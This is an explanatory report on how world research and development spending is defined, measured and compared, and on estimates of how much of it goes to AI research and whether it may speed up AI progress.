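# World spending on research and development and its role in speeding up AI progress

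## What research spending is and how it enters AI forecasts

Research and development (R&D) is organised work to discover something new or find new uses for existing knowledge. Businesses do most of it, and universities, government laboratories and non-profit organisations do the rest. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that sets the standards for these statistics, estimates that world R&D spending may have reached 3.8 trillion dollars in 2024 (OECD 2026). Estimates range from about 3 to 4 trillion dollars a year, depending on the method used to compare currencies.

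A small but fast-growing part of research and development spending goes to artificial intelligence (AI), though there is no official world total. The OECD notes that statisticians do not yet have a standard definition of AI investment as a category of asset, and that such investment overlaps with spending on computer equipment, software, databases and research. Estimates therefore have to be built largely from company accounts.

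Forecasters of AI progress watch research spending because it pays for researchers and computing power, the two things developers need most. Some also expect AI systems to take over much of the research, in which case each advance could speed up the next.

### What counts as research and development

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* defines research and development as creative and systematic work that aims to increase the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of existing knowledge. Official statistics nearly everywhere follow this definition. The manual is the current edition of a guide that national experts first agreed in Frascati, Italy, in 1963. To qualify, an activity must aim at new findings, rest on original ideas, be uncertain in outcome or cost at the start, be planned and budgeted, and produce results that other researchers could reproduce. A company's findings must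 be new to its industry as well as to itself, but it may keep them secret if it records them for its own researchers.

The definition covers three types of work. Basic research seeks knowledge without a particular application in view, applied research seeks knowledge for a specific practical aim, and experimental development uses existing knowledge, and produces some more, to make or improve a product or process. In one of the OECD's examples, studying how a class of polymer-forming reactions behaves under various conditions is basic research, tuning one of those reactions to give a plastic with particular properties is applied research, and scaling that reaction up from the laboratory bench is experimental development. Most of the money goes to experimental development. In the United States, it received 67% of the total in 2023, while basic research received 15%, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled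 $937 Billion in 2023* from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal agency that compiles the count.

Software work counts as research and development if finishing the project depends on a scientific or technological advance. Creating a more efficient algorithm from a new technique counts, but building a website with existing tools or doing routine debugging of a finished system does not. Designing a new method for training AI models is therefore research and development, while running a chatbot for customers is a service, even if the same engineers do both on the same machines.

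A lot of the daily work at an AI company falls between those two cases. The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft released in February 2025, gives statisticians a stage-by-stage guide to this work. Collecting and labelling data counts as R&D only where it is an integral and exclusive part of a research project. Building and training a model is in most cases experimental development at best, whatever the engineers call it, unless a separate project sets out to study how models behave. The OECD likens evaluating a trained model to the last round of drug trials before approval, and would count it where it settles a real uncertainty in the research. It likens deployment more to a trial of a drug already on sale, which counts only if it brings a further advance. The presumption against counting is strongest for monitoring and maintenance.

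These rules leave much to the judgement of whoever fills in the survey form. When NCSES collected the American figures for 2023, some companies stopped counting spending that did not meet the definition, and the national total was meaningfully lower than earlier reports had implied. Published company accounts can be even less helpful. Amazon told the US financial regulator in 2016 that any separation of its research costs from its other development costs would be imprecise, and declined to provide one. The OECD cautions that this may not reflect what companies report confidentially to statistical offices, but outsiders estimating AI spending do not see those reports.

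### The standard measures

Gross domestic expenditure on research and development (GERD) is the total spent on that work inside a country in a year, whoever pays for it. Spending at a French company's laboratory in Texas counts toward the American figure, not the French one.

Research intensity is GERD divided by gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces in a year. In 2024 it was 2.7% across the OECD's members, and Israel's was the highest at 6.8%.

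The performer of research is the organisation that does the work, and the funder is the one that pays. The US federal government funded about 142 billion dollars of research in 2023 (at 2017 prices), of which its own laboratories and research centres performed 61 billion, universities 44 billion and businesses 27 billion. Wherever possible, statisticians calculate national totals from performers' reports, because performers know how they used the money and adding funders' reports would count each grant twice.

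Nominal spending is the amount of money spent at the time, and real spending is that amount adjusted for inflation. American research spending more than doubled in nominal terms, from $476 billion in 2014 to an estimated $993 billion in 2024. Based on the inflation-adjusted series from NCSES, the real increase was only about 60%.

Purchasing power parity (PPP) is a rate for converting between two currencies based on what each buys in its own country. Market exchange rates are instead based on what traders pay for each currency. China's research spending in 2024 was about half that of the United States at market rates, but slightly higher than US spending at PPP.

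### Compute, and who pays for it when

"Compute" means the computing work used to train, test or run AI models, and also the chips that supply it. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs the model on one example after another, measures how far each output is from the target, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Inference is running the finished model on new inputs, which doesn't change the numbers. A developer pays for the main training once per model, but pays for inference every time someone uses the model.

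AI research involves inference as well as training, because researchers constantly run models to test them and to generate data for training the next ones. Some training only fits a product to one client, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Question By Question Guidance* for its survey of business research excludes such work unless it significantly improves the underlying program. A more useful category than training or inference is research compute, which is the compute used for experiments, data generation and training rather than for serving customers. It includes the final training run, the single large computation that produces a released model.

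Chips also last for several years, so accountants spread their cost over those years. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on lasting assets such as chips and data centres. A year's research expense is the cost of research that the company charges against that year's income. It includes salaries and rented computing time, but only the year's depreciation on equipment the company owns, which is the part of the purchase price assigned to that year.

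Suppose a company buys chips for 5 billion dollars, expects them to last five years, and uses them for research 60% of the time. The purchase adds 5 billion dollars to its capital expenditure in the first year. Depreciation on the chips then adds 600 million dollars to its research expense in each of the five years. The chips add 3 billion dollars to GERD in the first year and nothing afterwards, because the OECD has statisticians record the research share of an asset in full when the company buys it and leave out depreciation.

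If the company instead rents the chips from a cloud provider, the rent for research use counts each year in both its research expense and GERD. The provider's purchase of the chips is ordinary investment in a computing business. Adding cloud companies' capital expenditure to the research budgets of the AI developers who rent from them would count much of the same hardware twice. Two figures for "AI spending" in the news may differ severalfold because one covers the purchase of hardware and the other covers a year's use of it.

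### The argument in five claims

The case for expecting higher research spending to speed up AI progress comes down to a chain of five claims:

1. Spending on AI research keeps rising.
2. The money buys more compute and more researchers.
3. More compute and more researchers yield better AI.
4. Better AI attracts more money.
5. Better AI also does research itself.

AI progress can increase research input through two feedback loops. In the first, better AI attracts customers and investors, whose money funds the next round of research. In the second, AI systems do work that human researchers used to do, so research input can grow even when the budget does not, although the budget still has to cover the compute those systems run on. A person can believe in the first loop and doubt the second. The first loop alone must eventually slow down, because the world's income limits how much can be spent.

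The claims also rest on different kinds of evidence. The claim that money buys compute and researchers is nearly a matter of accounting. Every dollar of research spending falls into some category, and the U.S. Census Bureau asks companies to divide theirs among a dozen categories, including salaries, stock-based pay, depreciation, and purchased services such as computing time. The accounts don't show how much a dollar buys. If AI researchers' pay doubles, a doubled salary budget hires no more of them than before, and adjusting for general inflation would miss most of that pay increase.

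The rise in spending is recorded for past years and forecast for later ones. Total research spending shows no sign of a take-off. Across the OECD, it grew by 2.6% after inflation in 2024, the same rate as in 2023. Any acceleration in AI progress that spending causes would have to come from the part that goes to AI, which official statistics describe least well.

Researchers can measure whether, and by how much, additional input improves AI, but doing so is difficult. They need a way to measure improvement, and they must separate the effects of compute, staff and data, which developers have been increasing at the same time. Economists express the relation as an idea production function, an equation that links research input and existing technology to the rate of technological progress. Hardly anyone doubts that a laboratory with ten times the compute will do better than it would have otherwise,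 so the size of the effect matters more for forecasts than its existence. A gain that shrinks quickly with each extra dollar supports a very different forecast from one that stays roughly steady.

The revenues of AI companies and the sums invested in them provide some evidence that better AI attracts more money. These figures cannot show how much of the investment was a response to what AI systems could already do and how much was a response to hopes about later systems. Any claim that the investment will continue is a forecast.

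The claim about AI doing research is the most speculative of the five and probably the most important. AI systems already do part of the work at the companies that develop them, and people can measure how much time this saves. A large and lasting acceleration is still a forecast, because it depends on how far AI can replace the scarcest inputs to research and on which inputs are scarce after it has replaced some of them.

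Official statistics would be poor at detecting such a change. Under the OECD's definition, the creative element in research needs a human contribution, and a project without a researcher does not qualify. According to the draft guidance on software, growing automation could also make building AI models routine, which might cast doubt on whether it counts as research and development. If AI systems took over most of the research at a laboratory, its recorded research spending could fall while its research sped up.

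## How the world total is estimated, and why the estimates differ

No organisation surveys the whole world's research, so every world total is a sum of national figures. Whoever adds them up must first estimate figures for countries that report late or not at all, convert the currencies into dollars, and choose which year's prices to use. Recent totals range from 2.87 trillion to 4.43 trillion dollars. Most of that gap comes from the choice of year and prices, and fairly little from disagreement about how much research the world does.

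### From national surveys to a world total

The count starts with the organisations that do the research. In the United States, NCSES surveys businesses, universities, government bodies and non-profit organisations separately each year, and adjusts some of the answers so that the surveys fit together. The estimate for non-profits still draws in part on a survey from 1996–97. About 78% of the $993 billion US total for 2024 comes from surveys in which companies and federal agencies projected their own spending, and NCSES expects to revise the total.

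The American series also has a break at 2023, when some companies stopped reporting spending that did not count as research. This lowered reported spending without any cut in actual research, so growth measured from 2022 or earlier to 2023 or later is probably too low. NCSES does not give the size of the drop. The 3.4% real growth that the OECD reports for the United States in 2024 compares 2023 with 2024, which both fall after the change.

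Many countries do not run such surveys every year, and some rarely run them. For non-member economies other than China, such as India and Brazil, the OECD relies partly on projections by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Together, these economies spend nearly 0.4 trillion dollars on research and development, about a tenth of the world total.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), another UN agency, fills gaps in the data by multiplying the last research intensity a country reported by its latest GDP (Bonaglia, Rivera León and colleagues, 2025, *Despite the Odds, Global R&D Spending Grew Again in 2024*). A country that last reported spending 0.5% of GDP on research in 2019 is therefore assumed to have spent 0.5% in 2024. Under this rule, estimated research spending grows exactly as fast as GDP in every country with a gap, so the estimates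 miss any boom or collapse in research there. Bonaglia and colleagues warn that the very low intensities they show for countries such as Viet Nam (0.42%) and Ethiopia (0.27%) may partly reflect outdated data. These errors hardly change the world total because the countries spend so little, but WIPO also applies the rule to larger countries that are merely late in reporting.

The next step is to convert spending to dollars. Most compilers use purchasing power parity (PPP), because a market exchange rate can move by 10% in a year even if the amount of research hasn't changed.

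Finally, the compilers choose between current prices and, for measuring real growth, the constant prices of a single year. Totals in constant prices soon look too low, because a figure for 2024 in 2015 prices is roughly what the research of 2024 would have cost in 2015.

### The published totals compared

The OECD estimates that the world spent 3.8 trillion dollars on R&D in 2024, at PPP and in 2024 prices. Its members account for 2.3 trillion of this and China for about 1 trillion. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) gives 3.48 trillion for the same year in the same units. The Board also used the OECD's database, but its total is about 0.3 trillion lower, mostly because it includes only the OECD's members and a selection of other economies.

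WIPO's world total for 2024 is 2.87 trillion dollars, nearly a trillion below the OECD's, but WIPO uses constant 2015 PPP dollars. American figures allow a rough check of how much this matters, because the PPP rate for the dollar is always 1, so only inflation separates spending in 2015 prices from spending in 2024 prices. Bonaglia and colleagues put American R&D spending in 2024 at 782 billion dollars in 2015 prices, and the National Science Board puts it at 1,009 billion in 2024 prices, which is 29% more. Raising WIPO's world total by 29% gives 3.7 trillion, very close to the OECD's.

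WIPO's newer figure is harder to explain. It expects research spending to reach 3.4 trillion dollars in 2026, according to *AI reshapes innovation investment as deep-science startups boom* (2026), by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The accompanying growth rates are 3.3% for 2025 and 3.6% for 2026, according to Cao Xiuying's *世界知识产权组织发布2026年全球创新指数* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Those rates would raise 2.87 trillion dollars to only 3.07 trillion.

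Neither news report gives the price base, but a move from 2015 to 2020 prices would explain the difference. The OECD uses 2020 as its base year and puts China's research spending in 2024 at 0.86 trillion dollars in those prices. WIPO's figure for China in 2015 prices is 0.79 trillion, so the change of base adds about 9%. Adding 9% to 3.07 trillion gives 3.36 trillion, which rounds to 3.4. WIPO may also have revised its data upwards, so the change of base is only a likely explanation. Comparing 2.87 trillion for 2024 with 3.4 trillion for 2026 would suggest growth of 18% in two years, while WIPO's own growth rates add up to 7%.

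The highest total comes from R&D World, a trade magazine that has tracked research spending since 1959. Its *2026 Global R&D Funding Forecast* (2026) projects that the 40 largest research economies will spend 4.43 trillion dollars at PPP in 2026 and roughly 5 trillion in 2028. Two years of growth and inflation explain most of the gap between the 2026 projection and the OECD's figure. If the OECD's 3.8 trillion grew at WIPO's real rates and prices rose by 3% a year, it would reach 4.3 trillion in 2026. The magazine's projection is still slightly higher, even though it leaves out the smaller economies.

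The magazine's older totals do not belong in the same series as its new one. R&D World's *Global R&D Funding Forecast 2024* had a world total of 2.53 trillion dollars, and the web page that sells the new forecast still shows that figure, now for 2025. The new total is about three quarters higher, and world spending cannot have risen that much in a year or two. The old total does not fit the *2025 Global R&D Funding Forecast* (2025) either, which put US spending at 1.07 trillion and China's at 1.05 trillion. That would leave 0.41 trillion for everyone else, but the European Union alone spends about 0.6 trillion.

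| Source | Total (trillion dollars) | Year of the research | Prices | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 3.8 | 2024 | PPP, 2024 prices | World, partly from UNESCO projections |
| National Science Board | 3.48 | 2024 | PPP, 2024 prices | OECD members and selected others |
| Bonaglia and colleagues (WIPO) | 2.87 | 2024 | PPP, 2015 prices | World, with gaps filled from GDP |
| Xinhua, reporting WIPO | 3.4 | 2026, expected | Not stated, probably 2020 prices | World |
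| R&D World | 4.43 | 2026, forecast | PPP, probably 2026 prices | 40 largest research economies |

### How much a yuan buys

All of these totals, except possibly WIPO's newest, are explicitly at purchasing power parity (PPP). The choice between PPP and market exchange rates matters most for China, which spends far more on research than any other country with low prices.

China spent 3.93 trillion yuan on research and development in 2025, 8.2% more than in 2024, according to statistics bureau figures reported in Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026). Spending in 2024 was therefore about 3.63 trillion yuan, or just over 1 trillion dollars at the OECD's latest PPP estimate of about 3.5 yuan to the dollar. The National Science Board gives a more exact figure of 1.028 trillion dollars, compared with 1.009 trillion for the United States.

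At the 2024 market exchange rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the same yuan come to about half as much, or 0.5 trillion dollars. That is about 50% of the American total, which matches the share in the OECD's explanatory note. But the note gives the exchange rate as 6 yuan to the dollar, and at that rate China would have spent 605 billion dollars, or 60% of the American total.

That change alone lowers the OECD's world total from 3.8 trillion dollars to 3.3 trillion. The OECD puts the European Union's spending at 60% of the American level at PPP but 43% at market rates, so converting it at market rates removes another 0.17 trillion. Converting the spending of India, Brazil and the other low-price economies in the same way would probably bring the world total somewhat below 3 trillion.

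Market rates can also mislead, because changes in the exchange rate look like changes in spending. Xinhua gives China's spending for 2025 as 584.5 billion dollars, which implies a rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The year before, spending was half a trillion dollars at 7.2 yuan. Chinese research spending therefore seems to have grown by 16% in dollars, but about half of that growth comes from the rise of the yuan.

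PPP avoids such jumps, but the OECD cautions that the available rates are "designed for GDP and not R&D" and that later price surveys may change them significantly. Statisticians calculate these rates by comparing prices across whole economies, including those of food, rents, haircuts and roads. Laboratories spend mainly on researchers' pay, equipment, materials and computing, and the price gap between two countries can be quite different for these things.

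The error can be large for imported chips. Suppose an AI chip costs 30,000 dollars everywhere. A laboratory in Shanghai pays 216,000 yuan for it at the market rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar. If statisticians convert that spending at 3.5 yuan to the dollar, they record the purchase as about 62,000 dollars, roughly twice what they would record for the same chip bought in Seattle.

Differences in researchers' pay could bias the total in either direction. If the gap between Chinese engineers' lower pay and that of equally good American engineers is wider than the gap in general prices, the PPP rate understates how much research China gets for its money. If the best researchers can earn similar salaries anywhere in the world, the PPP rate overstates how much research China gets.

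As a rough illustration, suppose 30% of China's research money went on goods that cost the same everywhere, and the ordinary PPP rate was right for the rest. China's total for 2024 would then be about 0.88 trillion dollars, or 87% of the American figure. The true share of such goods is uncertain and surely differs between, say, a chip designer and a university history department. The market rate is the better measure for a budget spent largely on imported chips.

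This uncertainty affects the widely reported claim that China passed the United States in research spending in 2024. Hourihan made the claim in *It's Official*, an article for the Association of American Universities, and the OECD's figures put China ahead by less than 2%. But when the OECD uses the PPP rate from the benchmark year 2020, about 4 yuan to the dollar, it puts China at 90–95% of the American level. The evidence suggests that the two countries do roughly the same volume of research, but it is not settled which does more.

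### Who does the research

The United States and China together accounted for 59% of research spending in the National Science Board's total for 2024, or about 54% of the OECD's larger total. China's share rose from 5% in 2000 to 30% in 2024, while the American share fell from 39% in 2000 to 31% in 2010 and 29% in 2024. The European Union had 18% in 2024 and Japan 7%. Most of China's gain since 2010 has therefore come from the shares of Europe and Japan. Bonaglia and colleagues estimate that, in constant prices, Chinese research spending grew almost twentyfold between 2000 and 2024, while American spending about doubled.

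Research spending has also grown as a share of world GDP, from 1.48% in 2000 to about 2% in 2024. But about 72% of economies spend less than 1% of their GDP on research, and over half spend less than 0.5%.

Companies carry out most of the research and development in the large research economies. Their share across the OECD was 73% in 2024, up from 67% in 2010, and it is about 77% in both the United States and China. But in India, Mexico, Egypt and several other poorer countries, private money pays for less than 40% of research.

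In 2025 China spent 3.2 trillion of its 3.93 trillion yuan of R&D money, or 81%, on experimental development, the stage closest to finished products, compared with about two thirds in the United States. Basic research received only 7%, about half the American share, but spending on it grew by 13.3%, faster than spending on applied research or experimental development.

The mix of industries also differs widely between countries, so the same total can pay for very different kinds of research. Information technology industries did 45% of American business research in 2022, 55% of South Korea's and 82% of Taiwan's. The motor industry did 28% of Japan's, and 34% of Germany's in 2021. Drug companies did 17% of business research in the United States, a larger share than in the other leading research economies.

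Company accounts give more detail. The European Commission's *2025 Industrial Research & Development Investment Scoreboard* covers the 2,000 companies in the world that spend the most on research. In 2024 they spent 1,446 billion euros, 6.3% more than in 2023. Software companies accounted for 24.9% of this, makers of computing and communications hardware for 22.0%, health companies for 19.9% and car makers for 13.6%. The five largest spenders were Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, and the Commission finds that they are making corporate research more concentrated.

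The Commission estimates that the 2,000 companies account for over 90% of the research that businesses fund worldwide. But dividing their spending by the OECD's world total would be a mistake, because company accounts use market exchange rates and count all of a company's research in its home country, wherever its laboratories are. They also follow accounting rules, which differ from the OECD's definition of research. Amazon refuses to report its research costs separately, so the OECD's *The case for timely business R&D data* (2026) estimates them from the company's research tax credits.

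Estimates of growth in corporate research spending also depend on the sample and the method. WIPO's *Global Innovation Tracker* (2025) used the accounts of 1,510 of the top 2,000 companies and found that spending, measured in dollars, grew about 3% in 2024, or 1% after inflation. The Commission's estimate for similar companies in the same year is 6.3%.

### Growth, and the fall in government budgets

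World research spending has nearly tripled since 2000 after inflation, growing by about 4.5% a year on average. Recent growth has been slower. WIPO's figures are 6.3% for 2019, 4.7% for 2022, 4.4% for 2023, about 3% for 2024 and 3.3% for 2025. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026) describes 2025 growth in innovation investment, which also includes venture capital, as "mostly below trend".

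The first estimates of a year's growth in R&D spending have tended to be too low. WIPO originally put growth in 2023 at 2.9% and later revised this to 4.4%. In September 2025 it forecast growth of 2.3% for 2025, which would have been the weakest since 2010, but a year later it reported 3.3%. This is probably because WIPO bases these forecasts on GDP growth, and research spending has grown faster than GDP for most of the past quarter century. Its forecast of 3.6% for 2026 may be too low for the same reason.

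Real growth averages around 3% but varies widely between countries. In 2024, it was 3.4% in the United States and over 5% in Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, but only 0.4% in the European Union, and German spending fell. China's 8.2% growth in 2025 is not adjusted for inflation. But China makes up about 27% of the world's research spending at PPP, so growth at that rate would contribute roughly two of the world's 3.3 percentage points.

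Meanwhile, *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (Gibson, 2026) reports from new OECD data that government research budgets across the OECD's mostly rich member countries fell by 3.7% after inflation in 2024 and by another 2.7% in 2025, and are now lower than in 2020. The United States cut its budget by 7.8%, Japan by 3.7% and Germany by 0.9%. The OECD revises these figures too. In March 2026, it had put the 2024 fall at 4.1%.

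In 2024, government budgets for energy and environmental research fell by 8.0%, while those for defence research grew by 1.2% across the OECD and by far more in the European Union (11.5%) and Japan (17.9%). General funding for universities also rose.

Budgets record what governments allot, so a cut may take some time to reach laboratories. Spending on research by government organisations was still growing by over 3% in 2024, according to the OECD. Budget figures also leave out tax breaks for companies that do research, which rose from 6% of OECD governments' support for research in 2000 to 18% in 2024. Part of the long-run change is therefore a switch from grants to tax relief, which largely leaves the choice of topics to companies.

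In China, by contrast, government spending on science and technology rose by 4.4% in 2025, to 1.32 trillion yuan, according to *China now spends 2.8% of its economy on research* (2026), a staff article on ChinaTechNews.com. Local governments provided about two thirds of it. China's total research spending grew about twice as fast, and companies supplied 73.7% of that increase.

Research spending is now growing fastest at a few very large companies. The OECD tracks the quarterly accounts of 60 of the world's biggest research spenders, and Gibson reports that their research spending grew 5.6% after inflation in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was 13.9% higher than a year earlier. Software and computer services companies raised their spending by 23%, hardware and electronics companies by 20%, and life sciences companies by 2%. Spending by car and aerospace companies fell for the fourth half-year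 in a row.

R&D spending grew fastest at Nvidia, Meta and Samsung Electronics, and the OECD infers from company reports that much of the increase in hardware and software research is related to advanced AI models. This increase will take time to appear in official national figures. The OECD plans to publish its first official spending data for 2025 at the end of March 2027, and data covering the 2026 surge will come later.

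## How much of the money goes to AI

The world spent very roughly 140 to 310 billion dollars on AI research in 2025, which would be 3% to 8% of all research spending. The range is wide because no statistical office publishes a world total. The best official series covers only businesses in the United States and ends in 2023. Company accounts are more recent, but most don't separate AI from other research, and neither do most government budgets. The much larger sums in the news, for venture capital and data centres, mainly cover things other than AI research.

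### What American businesses report

NCSES and the Census Bureau survey businesses with ten or more employees every year, and they added questions on AI research in 2018. The answers since 2020 show fast growth in spending on AI research, with a large jump in 2023.

| Year | AI research by businesses in the US (billion dollars) | Growth on the year before | Share of all business research in the US |
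|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20.6 | | about 4% |
| 2021 | 28.9 | 40% | about 5% |
| 2022 | 37.0 | 28% | about 5% |
| 2023 | about 65 | 76% | about 9% |

AI's share was only about 3% in 2019, according to an analysis by Hannah Rubinton and Bontu Ankit Patro of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reported in EconoTimes' *US businesses fund larger share of corporate research spending* (2026). Even after the jump, businesses spent less on AI research than on biotechnology (136 billion dollars in 2023) and far less than on software (302 billion), the National Science Board reports. These categories overlap, so work on a new language model can count as both software and AI.

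AI research is concentrated in certain industries and in large companies. Rubinton and Patro found that the information industry, which includes software publishers and internet companies, put about 20% of its research budget into AI in 2023, while most other industries they examined put in less than 5%. In 2021, businesses with at least 250 employees made up 12% of the companies doing AI research but did 89% of it, according to NCSES's *Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector* (2024). Some 3,960 companies did AI research in 2022, so the national figure depends mostly on what a few hundred of them report.

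Companies decide for themselves which projects count as AI research, and the definition is broad. NCSES describes AI as a field "devoted to making machines intelligent" and gives examples that range from speech recognition and machine vision to text analytics and systems that forecast sales. A supermarket chain that develops a new method for predicting demand for strawberries can therefore report AI research, just as OpenAI can. A chip designer might put work on AI chips under AI, nanotechnology, both or neither. NCSES lists differences in how companies interpret its definitions as a known source of error, but has no measure of its size.

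The 2023 jump in AI research spending is somewhat suspicious. It was 28 billion dollars, while spending on all American business research grew by about 30 billion, to the 722 billion reported in NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. Taken at face value, these figures mean that AI accounted for more than 90% of the growth.

The 2023 change in reporting practices can't explain this, because it lowered the amounts companies reported, though it may have raised AI's share slightly by shrinking the total. NCSES also lists no change to the AI questions that year.

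Relabelling probably explains part of the jump. After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, companies had good reason to start calling some of their existing work AI. Software's share of business research fell from about 43% in 2021 to nearly 42% in 2023, while AI's share rose by about four percentage points. Most AI work is also software work, so AI seems to have grown largely within a software share that wasn't growing. The survey doesn't show how much of this growth came from companies moving money from other software to AI and how much came from renaming existing projects.

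The series is also uncertain because it relies partly on estimates. NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, a table for 2022, flags more than half of the AI total as coming from imputation and reweighting. Imputation fills a blank answer using the company's earlier reports or data from similar companies, and reweighting lets the companies that answered stand in for those that did not. By comparison, about 70% of the 2023 total for all American business research came from actual reports or data of equal quality. If a few very large companies left the AI question blank in 2022 and answered it in 2023, the recorded growth could be much higher or lower than the true growth.

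NCSES has since put total business research for 2024 at 765 billion dollars, according to SSTI's *Useful Stats*, a series from a non-profit that promotes regional technology development. But in November 2026, Rubinton and Patro's latest AI figure was still for 2023. If AI kept its 9% share, it received 69 billion dollars in 2024. If its share rose by another four points, it received almost 100 billion.

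### What company accounts add

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent 9.74 billion dollars on research in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. That was more than the ongoing research spending of Merck, Pfizer or any of five other large drug companies. Nearly all of Anthropic's research spending goes to AI, because the company does little besides develop and sell AI models.

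Anthropic's expense for compute and infrastructure was 8.945 billion dollars in the first half of 2026, up from 2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The company disclosed its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to list its shares on a stock exchange.

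Anthropic's research expense and compute spending overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. Together they come to 18.69 billion dollars, but the company's operating costs were only about 16.98 billion (16.29 billion of revenue plus an operating loss of 0.69 billion). At least 1.7 billion dollars must therefore appear in both figures, as compute that researchers used. The true overlap is larger, because the operating costs also include sales, administration and other expenses that belong to neither figure.

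Anthropic's net loss is also a poor measure of its research spending. The loss for the half-year was 80.7 billion dollars, but 72.4 billion of this came from revaluing financial instruments such as convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) rather than from spending on research.

Figures for earlier years come mostly from press reports. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, used reporting by The Information to estimate that Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 were about 9.7 billion dollars, including 4.1 billion for training models. Anthropic's research expense in the first half of 2026 was about as large as its estimated total spending in 2025. The comparison is rough because the 2025 total excludes depreciation and comes from projections made near the end of that year.

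Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half. At its first-half pace, Anthropic would spend 19.5 billion dollars on research in 2026, but the actual figure will probably be well above that.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on research compute in 2024, not including researchers' pay. Josh You finds that OpenAI's total compute spending has been tripling each year. If research compute had grown at the same rate, it would have reached 15 billion dollars in 2025. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since a company with fast-growing sales is likely to devote a larger share of its compute to customers.

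Better data exist for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed documents on their revenue and spending. Epoch AI could therefore use the companies' own figures, whereas its estimates for Anthropic in 2025 depended on leaks.

Alphabet and Meta also publish audited accounts, but outsiders can't tell from their research totals how much went to AI. Alphabet's total covers Google's Gemini models, phone software, search features and self-driving cars. Meta's covers AI models, virtual-reality headsets and social media apps. Some projects are hard to classify even for people inside the company. For example, a new system for ranking advertisements uses machine learning, so it could count as AI research under the American survey's definition, but it wouldn't help produce a better chatbot.

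Combining the survey with the accounts still gives a rough figure. The European Commission's count of the 2,000 largest corporate research budgets implies that software companies spent about 360 billion euros on research in 2024. If 20% of this went to AI, as in the American information industry a year earlier, they spent about 72 billion euros on AI research. All the other companies on the list spent about 1,086 billion euros on research, and a 5% share for AI, which is generous for most industries, adds 54 billion. The total is 126 billion euros, or about 135 billion dollars. Applying the 20% share to Alphabet and Meta, the two companies that matter most here, would be riskier because they have probably moved much further into AI than the average software company.

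Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, analysed what executives of American listed companies said about AI on calls with investors. They found that the growth in these companies' research and capital spending in 2025 came entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI. This fits with AI driving the increase but doesn't prove it. The largest technology companies would have been both optimistic about AI and able to raise their budgets for other reasons, and optimism on a call doesn't show what the research money was spent on.

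The OECD's quarterly tracker of large research spenders also leaves out several fast-growing companies working on advanced AI. Gibson notes that they are approaching the size at which the OECD might add them. Until it does, the tracker, which is the best early indicator of corporate research spending, won't include their growth.

### Public budgets

Governments pay for AI research at universities, public laboratories and defence agencies, but their budgets rarely show how much. Countries report their research funding to the OECD by purpose, such as health, energy or defence. A project that uses machine learning to find new drugs would normally fall under health, and one that trains a drone to recognise targets would fall under defence.

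Much government research money isn't tied to a specific purpose. Gibson reports that governments in the OECD aimed 66.4% of their research budgets at particular policy goals in 2025, and those in the European Union only 44.2%. The rest went to research councils that fund many fields and to universities as general support. Government budgets don't show whether a university used that support to hire an AI researcher or a medieval historian. The EU figures also leave out research programmes paid for from the EU's own budget, so a complete review of national budgets would still miss the AI projects that the EU funds directly.

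The United States does better on this point, because federal agencies report their requests for AI research funding separately to an office that coordinates computing research across the government. *U.S. federal AI R&D budget by agency, FY2025 request* (2026), a chart by the data company MarketStats.ai, ranks agencies by these requests, though Congress may grant more or less than an agency requests.

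The US federal government committed 194 billion dollars to research of all kinds in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the National Science Board. Even if 10% of that had gone to AI, which seems far too high, the total would have been 19 billion dollars, less than a third of what US businesses spent on AI research the year before. The business figures would also already include some of that money. In 2022, American companies did 3.6 billion dollars of AI research that others paid for, and the federal government is one of the customers that commission such work.

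China's government spent 1.32 trillion yuan (about 197 billion dollars at the market exchange rate) on science and technology in 2025, so each 1% for AI would again be about 2 billion dollars. Local governments provide most of that money, which makes it harder to add up what goes to AI. A public fund that buys shares in an AI company is investing rather than paying for research, and the company's own research budget will include whatever the company later spends on research.

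### Venture capital and data-centre spending

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in exchange for shares. AI companies received 53% of venture capital in 2025 and 77% in the first half of 2026. The National Science Board puts worldwide venture investment at $354 billion in 2024. If the total had stayed the same in 2025, AI companies would have raised about $190 billion.

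That sum does not measure research spending. A developer may keep the money in the bank for two years, or spend it on advertising or on running models for customers. A company that raises money to sell an AI tool for lawyers may do almost no research. Venture figures also exclude any research that a mature developer pays for from sales.

Venture capital is a poor measure of what companies now spend on research, though it may help predict which of them will be able to spend more later. Worldwide venture investment fell from 694 billion dollars in 2021 to 327 billion in 2023, while, according to the survey, American businesses more than doubled their spending on AI research.

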